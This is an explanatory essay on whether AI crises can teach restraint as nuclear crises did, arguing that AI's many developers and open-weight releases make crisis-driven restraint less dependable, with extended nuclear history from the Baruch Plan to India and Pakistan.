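# Learning from crises with few actors or many: nuclear weapons and AI

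## Why might the number of actors decide whether a crisis teaches restraint?

The United States dropped two nuclear weapons on Japan in August 1945, before any institution existed to control them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons, was founded in 1957. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests followed in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb, in 1968. Over the same years the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other repeatedly, most dangerously in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

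Many scholars think nuclear crises helped produce the rules of restraint. Steven Miller (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?*, describes half a century in which crises and near misses spurred governments to gradually build an order meant to reduce nuclear dangers. d'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, makes a stronger claim, that nuclear crises sobered everyone who went through them and rival states learned to accommodate each other "as a survival tactic" through hotlines and periods of détente.

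Some people now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to follow the same course. In September 2026, the Channel 4 News journalist Siobhan Kennedy reported in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* that many were drawing the parallel, though no truce between the United States and China was in sight. The hopeful argument is roughly that AI, too, has arrived before the institutions that might control it, and that sooner or later a crisis will frighten the people in charge into accepting limits, as Washington and Moscow did. A crisis here means an accident, attack or near-disaster serious enough to make decision-makers reconsider what they are doing. Writers on AI policy often call this a "warning shot". Limits that come about in this way are crisis-driven restraint.

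### The objection from numbers

In the 1960s, very few people had to be frightened for a crisis to lead to restraint. *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*, from IGCC, a University of California institute on global conflict, gives the example of President Kennedy, who decided on his own in 1963 to declare that the United States would stop testing above ground. A couple of months later, three governments signed the test ban. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Sagan (2022) count "effectively three" nuclear powers during the Cold War, treating Britain and France as part of the American side. They list this small number among four common explanations for why nobody used the weapons.

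AI development is structured differently. Frontier developers, such as ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, lead the field with models that are among the most capable in existence. Near-frontier developers have models that match what frontier models could do some months earlier. Some developers also publish open-weight models by posting the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and no one can recall it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that users can also cheaply remove a model's safety guardrails by training it a little more on dangerous data.

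An actor is any firm, group or government that can decide by itself to build, release or use a dangerous technology. On that definition a single open release can create a large number of new actors, none of whom had to build anything. The objection to the hopeful argument starts from there, and it has four premises:

1. Nuclear learning had to happen in only a few governments. The evidence here is historical: who had the weapons, who could order their use, and what those people came to believe.
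2. Many actors can build dangerous AI. Counts of developers bear on this, as do the distribution of computing power and the time others need to match a new capability.
3. One actor's failure to learn may be enough for disaster. This is partly a claim about the technology (how much harm one system could do, and whether anyone could defend against it), so the evidence is mostly theory and expert judgement, with some help from other dangerous technologies.
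4. A crisis does not reliably teach everyone. Industries with many operators and long accident records offer evidence, and so does the behaviour of AI companies and governments after the incidents of 2026.

Therefore restraint that depends on crises is much less dependable for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If every actor learned restraint from a crisis, the number of actors would hardly matter. If a careless actor could do only local damage, the others could absorb it. The conclusion is only that actors are less likely to all learn restraint from a crisis when there are many of them, so a person can accept it and still think that a crisis would help.

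The claim that only a few nuclear governments *had* to learn leaves open whether they did. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in their chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, think the governments mostly did not. If Bell and Miller are right, the hopeful argument loses its precedent, but the contrast with AI also shrinks, because AI would be falling short of a rather poor record. A critic of the hopeful argument therefore cannot comfortably hold both that the superpowers learned little and that AI compares badly with their success.

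### What counts as learning

Political scientists have argued for decades about what "learning" means. Bell and Miller use a deliberately minimal definition, which counts any new inference that an individual draws from "observation, experience, or mentoring", whether or not it is true or wise. Nuclear learning is a narrower concept, meaning a change in what leaders or institutions believe about nuclear weapons that comes from experience and shows in their policy.

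The idea of nuclear learning owes most to the political scientist Joseph Nye, who applied it to the superpowers in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987). As Bell and Miller reconstruct it, the optimistic version usually holds that states' behaviour changes over time, that it becomes more cautious, and that changed beliefs are the cause. Any of these claims can be wrong. Two rivals may calm down because they have settled the dispute that divided them, without learning anything about the weapons. A state may also learn something that makes it more dangerous, which still counts as learning under the thin definition. On Bell and Miller's reading, Pakistan learned that nuclear weapons reduce the risk of retaliation and so make aggression safer.

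Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, makes a more basic objection to the optimists. He argues that leaders have to learn two quite different things: what nuclear weapons do, and which actions make their use more likely. The optimists tend to treat caution as built into the technology, because they think the bomb is so obviously terrible that anyone who owns one will be careful.

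Factual learning concerns what the weapon does, while causal learning, which Knopf calls inferential, concerns which policies are safe given those facts. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader during the Cuban crisis, described going through both within about a week, in an account Nye quotes in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011). When he took office and learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days. Then he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons", and slept again, but he added that "all the same we must be prepared". Other people have drawn different conclusions from the same facts. Knopf notes that some conclude that the weapons must be eliminated, some that forces should be designed so that neither side has a reason to strike first, and some that superiority is what matters.

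Causal learning is much harder than factual learning, and a dramatic event may make it harder still by making one lesson too vivid. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, writes that inferences from experience often influence policy far more than the evidence warrants. His example is the "lessons of Munich", the failed appeasement of Hitler in 1938, which American and British leaders later invoked in Korea, Suez, Cuba, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf. With AI, the factual part might be fairly easy. If a model broke into a hospital network, everyone would know that models can do this. But the break-in would not settle the causal question of whether the right response is to stop training such models, test them longer, watch them more closely or hurry to build a better defensive one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions how an emergency could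 lead to robust changes instead of "shallow, local patches".

An institution can take longer to learn than its leader does, because its routines must change too. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers, told a civilian adviser, Robert Sprague, that if he saw Soviet planes massing he would destroy them on the ground. When Sprague protested that this was not national policy, LeMay answered, "It's my policy." Nye tells the story to show that different parts of a government learn different lessons at different speeds. A company would be in much the same position if its chief executive were alarmed but its product teams were not.

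Actors may learn from their own crises or, vicariously, from someone else's. With many actors, most learning would have to be vicarious, since few of them will be at the centre of any given event. *Michael Krepon’s Op-ed in Arms Control Wonk on Nuclear Learning* argues that coming late has advantages, because newer nuclear states have a long public record to study and can copy, adapt or reject older practices. Bell and Miller report that scholars disagree about whether states learn vicariously at all.

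Finally, learning and restraint can occur separately. Nye writes that American and Soviet beliefs about the danger of escalation, the spread of weapons and the cost of the arms race converged independently, and that more than two decades passed before formal cooperation followed. Restraint can also come without any learning. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) explains that controlling these materials therefore physically stops countries from building one, whatever their leaders believe. Restraint of this kind is probably the most promising answer to the objection from numbers, because an actor that someone else can stop does not need to have learned anything.

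### Whether nuclear history is the right guide

Many people think comparing AI to nuclear weapons does more harm than good. Afina and Lewis argue that because AI is general-purpose software, it has none of the physical bottlenecks that made nuclear inspection work. Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

The fullest survey of the scholarly work is Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws on nuclear history to discuss AI governance, and kept 43 pieces. They fall into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

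Hatz repeatedly lists the role of private or non-state developers as a difference between nuclear weapons and AI. The point appears in the introduction, among the criticisms of an "IAEA for AI", and in the side-by-side comparison of the two fields, with seven works cited across the three places. Hatz does not count how many of the 43 raise it, so the review shows that the objection is familiar but not how widely researchers share it. There is little doubt that private developers play a large role in AI. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

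Critics often confuse the number of developers with whether those developers are private, though. If a government took over its only AI company, the number of actors would stay the same. Thirty states with national AI programmes would raise every difficulty in the four premises, even if there were no private firms.

Hatz still finds the comparison useful, for reasons that do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear strategy provides terms for describing rivalry between actors who face a shared danger. The early plans to put atomic energy under international control failed, but they make similarly ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss. Learning why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI is also useful, and the objection about the number of actors is one such lesson. Hatz concedes a different weakness, that there has been only one nuclear age and no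 one can test how it would have gone with many more superpowers.

### What the number changes by itself

A crisis can fail to produce restraint for reasons unrelated to the number of actors. People may not accept that it was a crisis, or it may come too late. Several of the writers Hatz reviews doubt that people agree about AI risk nearly as much as they agreed about nuclear risk after Hiroshima. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could each end governments' ability to restrain AI, perhaps without anyone noticing the point of no return. Suppose, then, that everyone relevant agrees that something terrible nearly happened, and that there is still time to respond.

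Even two actors may not respond to a crisis with restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally. Because an actor would suffer the same harm either way, that harm doesn't affect its decision about whether to go first, and neither does a crisis that makes disaster look worse. Such a crisis may even speed up the race if each actor thinks its rival is more likely to cause a disaster. If an actor puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent if it deploys first and 30 per cent if its rival does, then the worse a disaster would be, the more reason it has to deploy first. On this model, a crisis helps only if it leads to new rules that change the payoffs, such as liability for harm. The result depends heavily on a winner-takes-all prize, but it is a reason not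 to blame a lack of restraint entirely on the number of actors.

Adding actors makes it harder for a crisis to teach restraint. Knopf argues that nuclear weapons will have the steadying effect optimists expect only if leaders in all the relevant states draw similar inferences. Two governments can compare their interpretations over a hotline, but dozens of AI developers with different owners, rivals and commercial pressures are likely to draw sincere but incompatible lessons from the same event.

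Actors that learn caution may later come under pressure to abandon it. Bell and Miller give the example of India, which began with a fairly restrained nuclear policy and faced pressure to abandon it once Pakistan had drawn the opposite lesson. Cautious actors also cannot easily teach restraint to others. Bell and Miller suggest that if the United States urged Pakistan or North Korea to adopt better safety controls, either might reasonably suspect a plan to make its weapons harder to use in a crisis. A small AI company has similar reason to be suspicious when the market leader calls for restraint.

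However, having more actors creates more incidents to study and a better chance that some actor finds the right response early, which the others can then copy. This helps where mistakes are survivable and copying is quick.

In one of the more hopeful scenarios in the literature, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a warning shot leads the United States and China to agree on measures such as limits on the size of new training runs. Before they agree, each government has gathered its AI companies into a single national project, so the scenario does not test whether many actors would learn from a crisis.

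## How did nuclear weapons stay in the hands of a few governments?

Every nuclear weapon so far has come from a national project, as that scenario has to assume for AI. In 1945 only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates the next three countries' first tests to October 1952 (Britain), February 1960 (France) and October 1964 (China). Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967 and has never admitted to it. India exploded a device in 1974 and called it peaceful. Pakistan tested in 1998, probably some years after it had working weapons, and North Korea tested in 2006. Some countries have given up their weapons. Carl Robichaud of the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy writes in the magazine Asterisk that South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989, and that Belarus, Kazakhstan and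 Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states today.

Informed people once expected far more countries to have nuclear weapons. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the four nuclear powers of the day might become ten by 1970, and he could imagine "15 or 20 or 25" during the 1970s. He was arguing for a test ban, and his forecast assumed that the effort would fail. He had some basis for it, as Robichaud recounts, because a month earlier the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study that named eight countries likely to have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of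 the eight eventually built it. McNamara also thought many more countries would follow as weapons became cheaper, but that did not happen.

### What kept the number low

Nobody can buy the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a weapon on an open market. A state has to enrich uranium, usually in thousands of centrifuges, or run a reactor and chemically separate the plutonium from its spent fuel (reprocessing). Both routes require large, expensive plants. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium (Hymans, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, 2013). Such plants are easier to spot than a laboratory, though inspectors and Western intelligence services missed Iraq's until 1991.

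Other barriers were weaker. The basic knowledge spread early. After the war the United States tried to monopolise high-grade uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use its own poor ore. Zaidi and Dafoe list this belief among the reasons the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, came as a surprise.

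Governments also kept the plants for themselves. Physics made this monopoly practical, but it took a law to establish it. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave a new federal commission ownership of fissile material and the facilities that produced it, and put weapons data under strict secrecy. Congress fought hard over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, but not over whether companies should be free to make bombs. In 1954 Congress let private companies own power reactors under licence, but weapons stayed with the government. This is why counting nuclear actors has usually meant counting governments.

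The same governments then spread much of the technology. Under its Atoms for Peace programme, the United States shared civilian nuclear facilities with friendly countries, and by 1960 many states were planning plants that could also make bomb fuel. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that year that "no country has resisted the temptation" to build the bomb once it could. From then on, the obstacles to building a bomb had to be largely political.

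Alliances helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to protect allies in Europe and Asia that had no nuclear weapons of their own, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. In this way, two governments kept much of the industrial world from building nuclear weapons, although Britain and France built them while allied with the United States.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968 and came into force in 1970. States that had already tested weapons promised not to pass on the technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other signatories promised not to acquire weapons and accepted inspections, in exchange for help with civil nuclear power. The treaty was weak at first, and Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence. At that stage France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan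 and South Africa stayed out, and inspectors could look only at what a government chose to declare. After the discovery of Iraq's programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote stricter rules, which about 140 states have since accepted. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), but its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

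Governments backed the treaty with sanctions and, occasionally, military strikes. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States and Israel struck Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. At least one of these strikes may have backfired. Hymans thinks the Iraqi reactor was no real threat and that its destruction prompted Saddam Hussein's secret weapons project.

Finally, many states that could have built the bomb chose not to. From the 1950s about a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued it, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the first, but most stopped. Latin American and Caribbean governments also drew up a treaty in 1967 that bans nuclear weapons from the whole region, and all 33 eventually signed it.

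### How much each cause mattered

Specialists disagree about which of these mattered most. In their introduction to *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021), Jennifer Knox and Sharon Squassoni report that most observers give the NPT the pivotal role. Robichaud puts more weight on the choices of individual governments and on the norm that developed around the treaty.

Hymans gives the treaty less credit. Seventeen states have launched a bomb project with a clear commitment from their leaders. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about seventeen years. Technical difficulty doesn't explain the slowdown, since the later projects should have gone faster with so many of the secrets already out. Hymans argues that the NPT is a poor explanation too, because inspections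 and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, well after the slowdown began. Lack of money doesn't explain it either, since the countries that failed were on average richer per head when they started than the ones that succeeded.

On this account, the difference was management. The first four nuclear powers let their scientists run their own work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most later projects belonged to rulers who interfered in technical decisions and preferred loyal people to competent ones. China's success fits this account because its project had an unusually good manager, General Nie Rongzhen, who shielded the experts from politics. The project finished in 1964, three years ahead of schedule. After the Cultural Revolution began two years later, top nuclear scientists ended up on pig farms.

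Hymans and Robichaud are partly answering different questions. Hymans explains why so many attempts to build a bomb failed, and Robichaud explains why there were so few attempts. If all seventeen projects had succeeded and no government had given up its weapons, there would be seventeen nuclear states, near the bottom of Kennedy's range. So failure explains a good part of the gap between today's nine and the number Kennedy feared. The rest is due to governments that never committed themselves to building a bomb. The NPT may have helped to dissuade them even while its inspections were as weak as Hymans says, because a government that joined was telling its neighbours that they did not need to arm against it.

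If Hymans is right, the number of nuclear states stayed small partly because leaders who had never learned caution managed their weapons programs badly. Their incompetence limited the spread of nuclear weapons because each of them had to build an industry before having a weapon. This matters for the comparison with AI because failing through bad management is different from showing restraint.

### The firms and smugglers behind the governments

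"A few governments" is a simplification. Private contractors worked in the American weapons programme from the start. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. General Electric and Westinghouse later sold power reactors abroad, and by the 1970s European firms were serious competitors. Some of this foreign trade directly supplied weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful use. Iraq's project in the 1980s came to depend heavily on foreign suppliers, whom Hymans calls "unreliable and exploitative".

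The best-known breach began in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm, a subcontractor to a European enrichment consortium. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and built the country's enrichment programme on them. He later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in several countries. Libya also received drawings for a warhead. The business collapsed after a cargo of centrifuge parts bound for Libya was intercepted in 2003. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed.

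Khan's network was an actor in its own right, which counts against the idea that nuclear restraint had to reach only a handful of governments. Still, Robichaud judges that the controls held up surprisingly well against it, and what happened to its customers supports this. Libya gave up its programme, Iran has no weapon, and North Korea has the bomb but made its first one with plutonium from its own reactor. Buyers of a centrifuge design still had to get thousands of machines working and feed them uranium for a long time, while other governments searched for the buildings that housed them.

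### India's test and the suppliers

India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 led a small number of governments to restrain a large number of firms. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes a committee of exporters that already existed under the NPT, with a list of goods that a country should sell only under inspection. The list covered equipment but not technology, and France, a major exporter, had not signed the treaty. In March 1974, two months before the test, American officials had warned that other suppliers might ignore the rules if they expected France to undercut them, and had proposed talks. The test then got the attention of Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, who had until then been dismissive of the NPT.

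Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference and a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters. He chose the quiet meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage. Seven countries founded the resulting group: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. French diplomats did not want to join what poorer countries would see as a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France. Kissinger won the French over by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus. As a result, even this small group worked on a "lowest common denominator" basis, agreeing only to what its most reluctant member would accept.

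In autumn 1975 the seven governments in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group approved voluntary guidelines that called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and listed the items that required inspection. Each government had to apply the guidelines to its own exporters. This matters for the objection from numbers because the controls did not depend on every exporter learning from the Indian test. A reactor salesman in Frankfurt or Pittsburgh needed an export licence from officials who had already learned from it.

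The group took in new members in 1976 but stopped meeting in 1978, because its members could not agree whether to require inspection of all a buyer's nuclear plants or only the imported ones. It did not meet again until the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's nuclear programme. The stricter rule therefore took a second crisis, more than fifteen years after the first. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) lists 48 participating governments, whose participation is still voluntary. The group later made an exception to its rules for India, whose 1974 nuclear test had prompted the group's creation.

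Suppliers can also do only so much, however well they learn. George Vest, the American official who helped set up the group, wrote at the time that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons by itself. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the whole regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Fissile material met that condition fairly well, and computer chips are the nearest equivalent for AI.

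### Why two governments could not agree in 1946

If a small number of actors were enough for agreement, the best chance came right after the war. Only two governments mattered much, they had just been allies, and everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. There was also a serious plan, proposed in March 1946 by a State Department committee advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, a United Nations authority would own all the world's fissile raw material and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory.

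Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the process would start with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to start by banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones within three months, with the veto intact. On 30 December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union still had its veto in the Security Council.

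Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. One was the order of the steps, because whichever side acted first would be exposed if the other backed out. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Inspection raised a similar problem, because any scheme open enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a mortal threat to Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine one that would have satisfied both.

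Neither government much wanted an agreement, either. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and thought it gave them leverage. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945. He nonetheless approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, according to documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. His foreign minister had reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it did not cover control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

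This is a single case, and the timing was bad, since one side was armed and the other was racing to catch up. But changing the number of parties would not have solved any of these problems. The same two governments did cooperate on negotiating the NPT from 1965, when both had large arsenals and the treaty's firm obligations fell mostly on other countries. They were much less successful at restraining themselves. According to Robichaud, they were still targeting each other with 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

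## Did those governments learn from their crises?

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. Kennedy had publicly warned Khrushchev not to put offensive weapons there, and Khrushchev had sent them secretly, hoping the Americans would have to accept them once they were in place. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites and invade. Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead, which gained time. After thirteen days Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in exchange for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Nye (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, calls the crisis probably the closest the world has come to a major nuclear war.

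Two agreements followed within a year. Messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, which they continued. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Nye calls the treaty the first significant arms control agreement. The three governments had been discussing a ban since 1958, so the crisis was not the treaty's only cause. Sachs, in *Threats of War, Chances for Peace*, credits Kennedy's political skill with turning the crisis into the start of arms control.

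France and China, which was a year away from its first test, refused to join. Both saw the treaty as a way for the leading powers to protect their lead. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The superpowers had already carried out hundreds of tests and were in a better position to stop, while France and China still needed the data. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence that the Cuban crisis had frightened them less, although neither had been at the centre of it. It also did limited damage, because the two countries responsible for most of the world's fallout had signed.

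### Nye's five areas

Nye's 1987 article argued that the superpowers learned something more general. Scholars at the time mostly explained American and Soviet behaviour by the balance of power. Nye accepted that no single set of rules governed the whole rivalry, but thought narrower sets, which political scientists call regimes, had developed in parts of it. Learning could lead to such rules, and the rules could encourage more learning. Nye looked at five areas of the nuclear relationship and found a different amount of learning in each.

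As leaders on both sides learned how destructive nuclear weapons were, they became less inclined to threaten nuclear use for political gain. Not all military officers agreed with them. According to Nye's notes, in 1965 a Soviet general, Talenskii, called it a dangerous illusion to think that nuclear war could still serve politics, while a lieutenant colonel, Rybkin, warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament".

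The two governments more clearly learned about control, which means preventing accidents, unauthorised launches and crises that get out of hand. The United States fitted many of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without a code. After setting up the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements on accidental nuclear war in 1971 and on dangerous encounters between their ships in 1972.

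They also learned about proliferation and came to work together against it. Nye was an official in the Carter administration when France agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, insisting that the plant was for civilian use. In mid-1977 he showed a senior French official intelligence that Pakistan was trying to build a bomb. "If this is true, we'll have to change our position," the official replied, and France later backed out of the sale. Nye says in the interview that information did more to change the French view than American pressure did. This is a participant's account, but if it is right, France changed course without a crisis of its own.

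The last two areas were arms-race stability, where neither side feels it must keep building to match the other, and force structure, which concerns whether each side's weapons could survive a first strike without threatening one. Bell and Miller's *The Limits of Nuclear Learning in the New Nuclear Age* notes that Nye found little learning in either area. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) supports this finding. It argues that the two governments held competing ideas of stability and used them to advance competing agendas, even though the preamble to START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both sides' long-range weapons, describes strategic stability as a common interest. By then arms control was "deeply embedded" in the relationship, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, so the two governments had apparently become used to negotiating without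 agreeing on what made them safe.

Nye found that the superpowers learned most where the same event would have hurt both. Neither stood to gain from an unauthorised launch, and by the 1960s neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, but each still hoped to gain from better missiles. If AI developers follow the same pattern, they will learn more readily from the theft of a model than from a crisis that calls the race itself into question.

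### Bell and Miller's case against learning

Bell and Miller think even this is too generous, and expect governments to learn the optimists' lessons only rarely. A great power can survive serious mistakes, so it has less need to correct them. If nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion, as the optimists say, they reduce that need further. The organisations that look after the weapons are mostly military and tend to prefer offensive plans, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check their conclusions.

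The evidence is also hard to interpret, because nuclear weapons usually stay in the background of a dispute and nobody can be sure what difference they made. Scholars still disagree even about whether the bomb caused Japan's surrender in 1945.

A government that does learn may draw a lesson that makes things worse. North Korea could reasonably conclude that its weapons have won concessions from the United States and weakened the American alliance with South Korea. The United States could reasonably conclude from the end of the Cold War that arms racing works.

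A government that learns restraint may also benefit little if its rival does not, since the rival can take advantage of it. An experienced nuclear power cannot always help a newcomer catch up, either. The United States interpreted the Non-Proliferation Treaty as barring it from even helping Pakistan learn about permissive action links. A rule meant to limit the number of nuclear states therefore made it harder for a newcomer to become safer. Governments could face the same choice over AI if sharing safety methods with a lagging developer also helped it build more capable systems.

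### The superpowers' record

Bell and Miller check the American and Soviet record for three lessons: that nuclear weapons are useful only for deterrence, that accepting mutual vulnerability is better than racing for superiority, and that governments must actively work to prevent accidents and miscalculations.

Bell and Miller find little sign of the first. President Nixon considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam more than once, and he put American nuclear forces on alert as a signal in October 1969 and again during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The Carter administration reportedly considered using smaller, battlefield nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Iran. Nuclear crises did become rarer after 1962, but Bell and Miller think the settlement of the main disputes in Europe explains the decline just as well.

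The superpowers also did not accept vulnerability. Both kept forces designed to be able to strike first. Over the Cold War, both also moved from plans for massive attacks towards more limited options, which a leader might find easier to use. The United States kept seeking superiority through accurate missiles and missile defences.

There is better evidence that they learned to prevent accidents. The United States had nineteen accidents involving nuclear weapons in the 1950s, twelve in the 1960s and only one between 1970 and 1980. These are raw counts, and some of the fall must be due to the end of routine flights by nuclear-armed bombers, which the United States stopped in 1968 after one crashed in Greenland. But that decision was a response to accidents, so it is a fairly good example of a crisis leading to restraint. The Soviet record is less well known and looks worse. In the 1980s alone,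 three Soviet submarines exploded or caught fire, and at least two of them were carrying nuclear weapons.

Both countries' warning systems kept failing. In 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer at the American air defence command, which then indicated that a large Soviet attack was on its way. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a few minutes from waking President Carter when the mistake was discovered. Faulty computer chips caused more false alarms the next year. In 1983 a Soviet officer received a satellite warning of incoming American missiles and decided, against procedure, not to pass it on. A few months later, Soviet officials seriously considered whether a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a first strike.

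Bell and Miller quote the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that learning about such dangers was "severely constrained". Learning seems to have worked best on faults that engineers understood and could fix one at a time, such as a bomb that anyone holding it could arm. Warning systems were more complicated and kept failing in new ways. AI systems are probably more like the warning systems, since developers often cannot predict how an AI system will fail.

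### India and Pakistan

When India and Pakistan openly tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, they could study the whole Cold War, so they are a good test of whether latecomers can learn from other countries' crises.

The start was promising. India had a small arsenal, intended only for retaliation, and stored its weapons unassembled under civilian control. Its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, said India and Pakistan now had no choice but to "live in mutual harmony". In February 1999 the two countries signed the Lahore Declaration, which covered talks on nuclear doctrine, a pause in testing and steps to prevent accidents.

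A few months later, Pakistani soldiers, whom their government passed off as insurgents, seized high ground near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Pakistan's leaders probably expected India to respond slowly for fear of escalation. India fought back, and Pakistan had to withdraw. The war made neither country more cautious. India concluded that it could fight and win a limited war against a nuclear power. Pakistan's civilian government held no proper inquiry, largely because it feared opposition from the army, and Pakistan later lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons.

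After militants attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, the Indian and Pakistani armies faced each other for ten months. *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* (Khan and Jacobs, 2014), which summarises a project with experts from India, Pakistan and the United States, reports that the two countries learned "different and exaggerated lessons" from this standoff. India decided that a long mobilisation could force Pakistan to change its policies, while Pakistan decided that its own mobilisation and nuclear weapons had deterred India. Both may have been wrong about what kept the peace, since Khan and Jacobs also conclude that American intervention defused almost all the region's crises.

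The two countries have taken greater risks since then. After Pakistani-backed gunmen killed more than 150 people in Mumbai in 2008, India considered retaliating but held back, partly for fear of nuclear war. In 2016 it sent troops across the line in Kashmir, and in 2019 its aircraft bombed a camp inside Pakistan. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days, and Indian missiles hit air bases well inside Pakistan. Between 2000 and 2020, India's arsenal also grew from between 25 and 40 warheads to about 150, and Pakistan's from between 15 and 20 to about 160.

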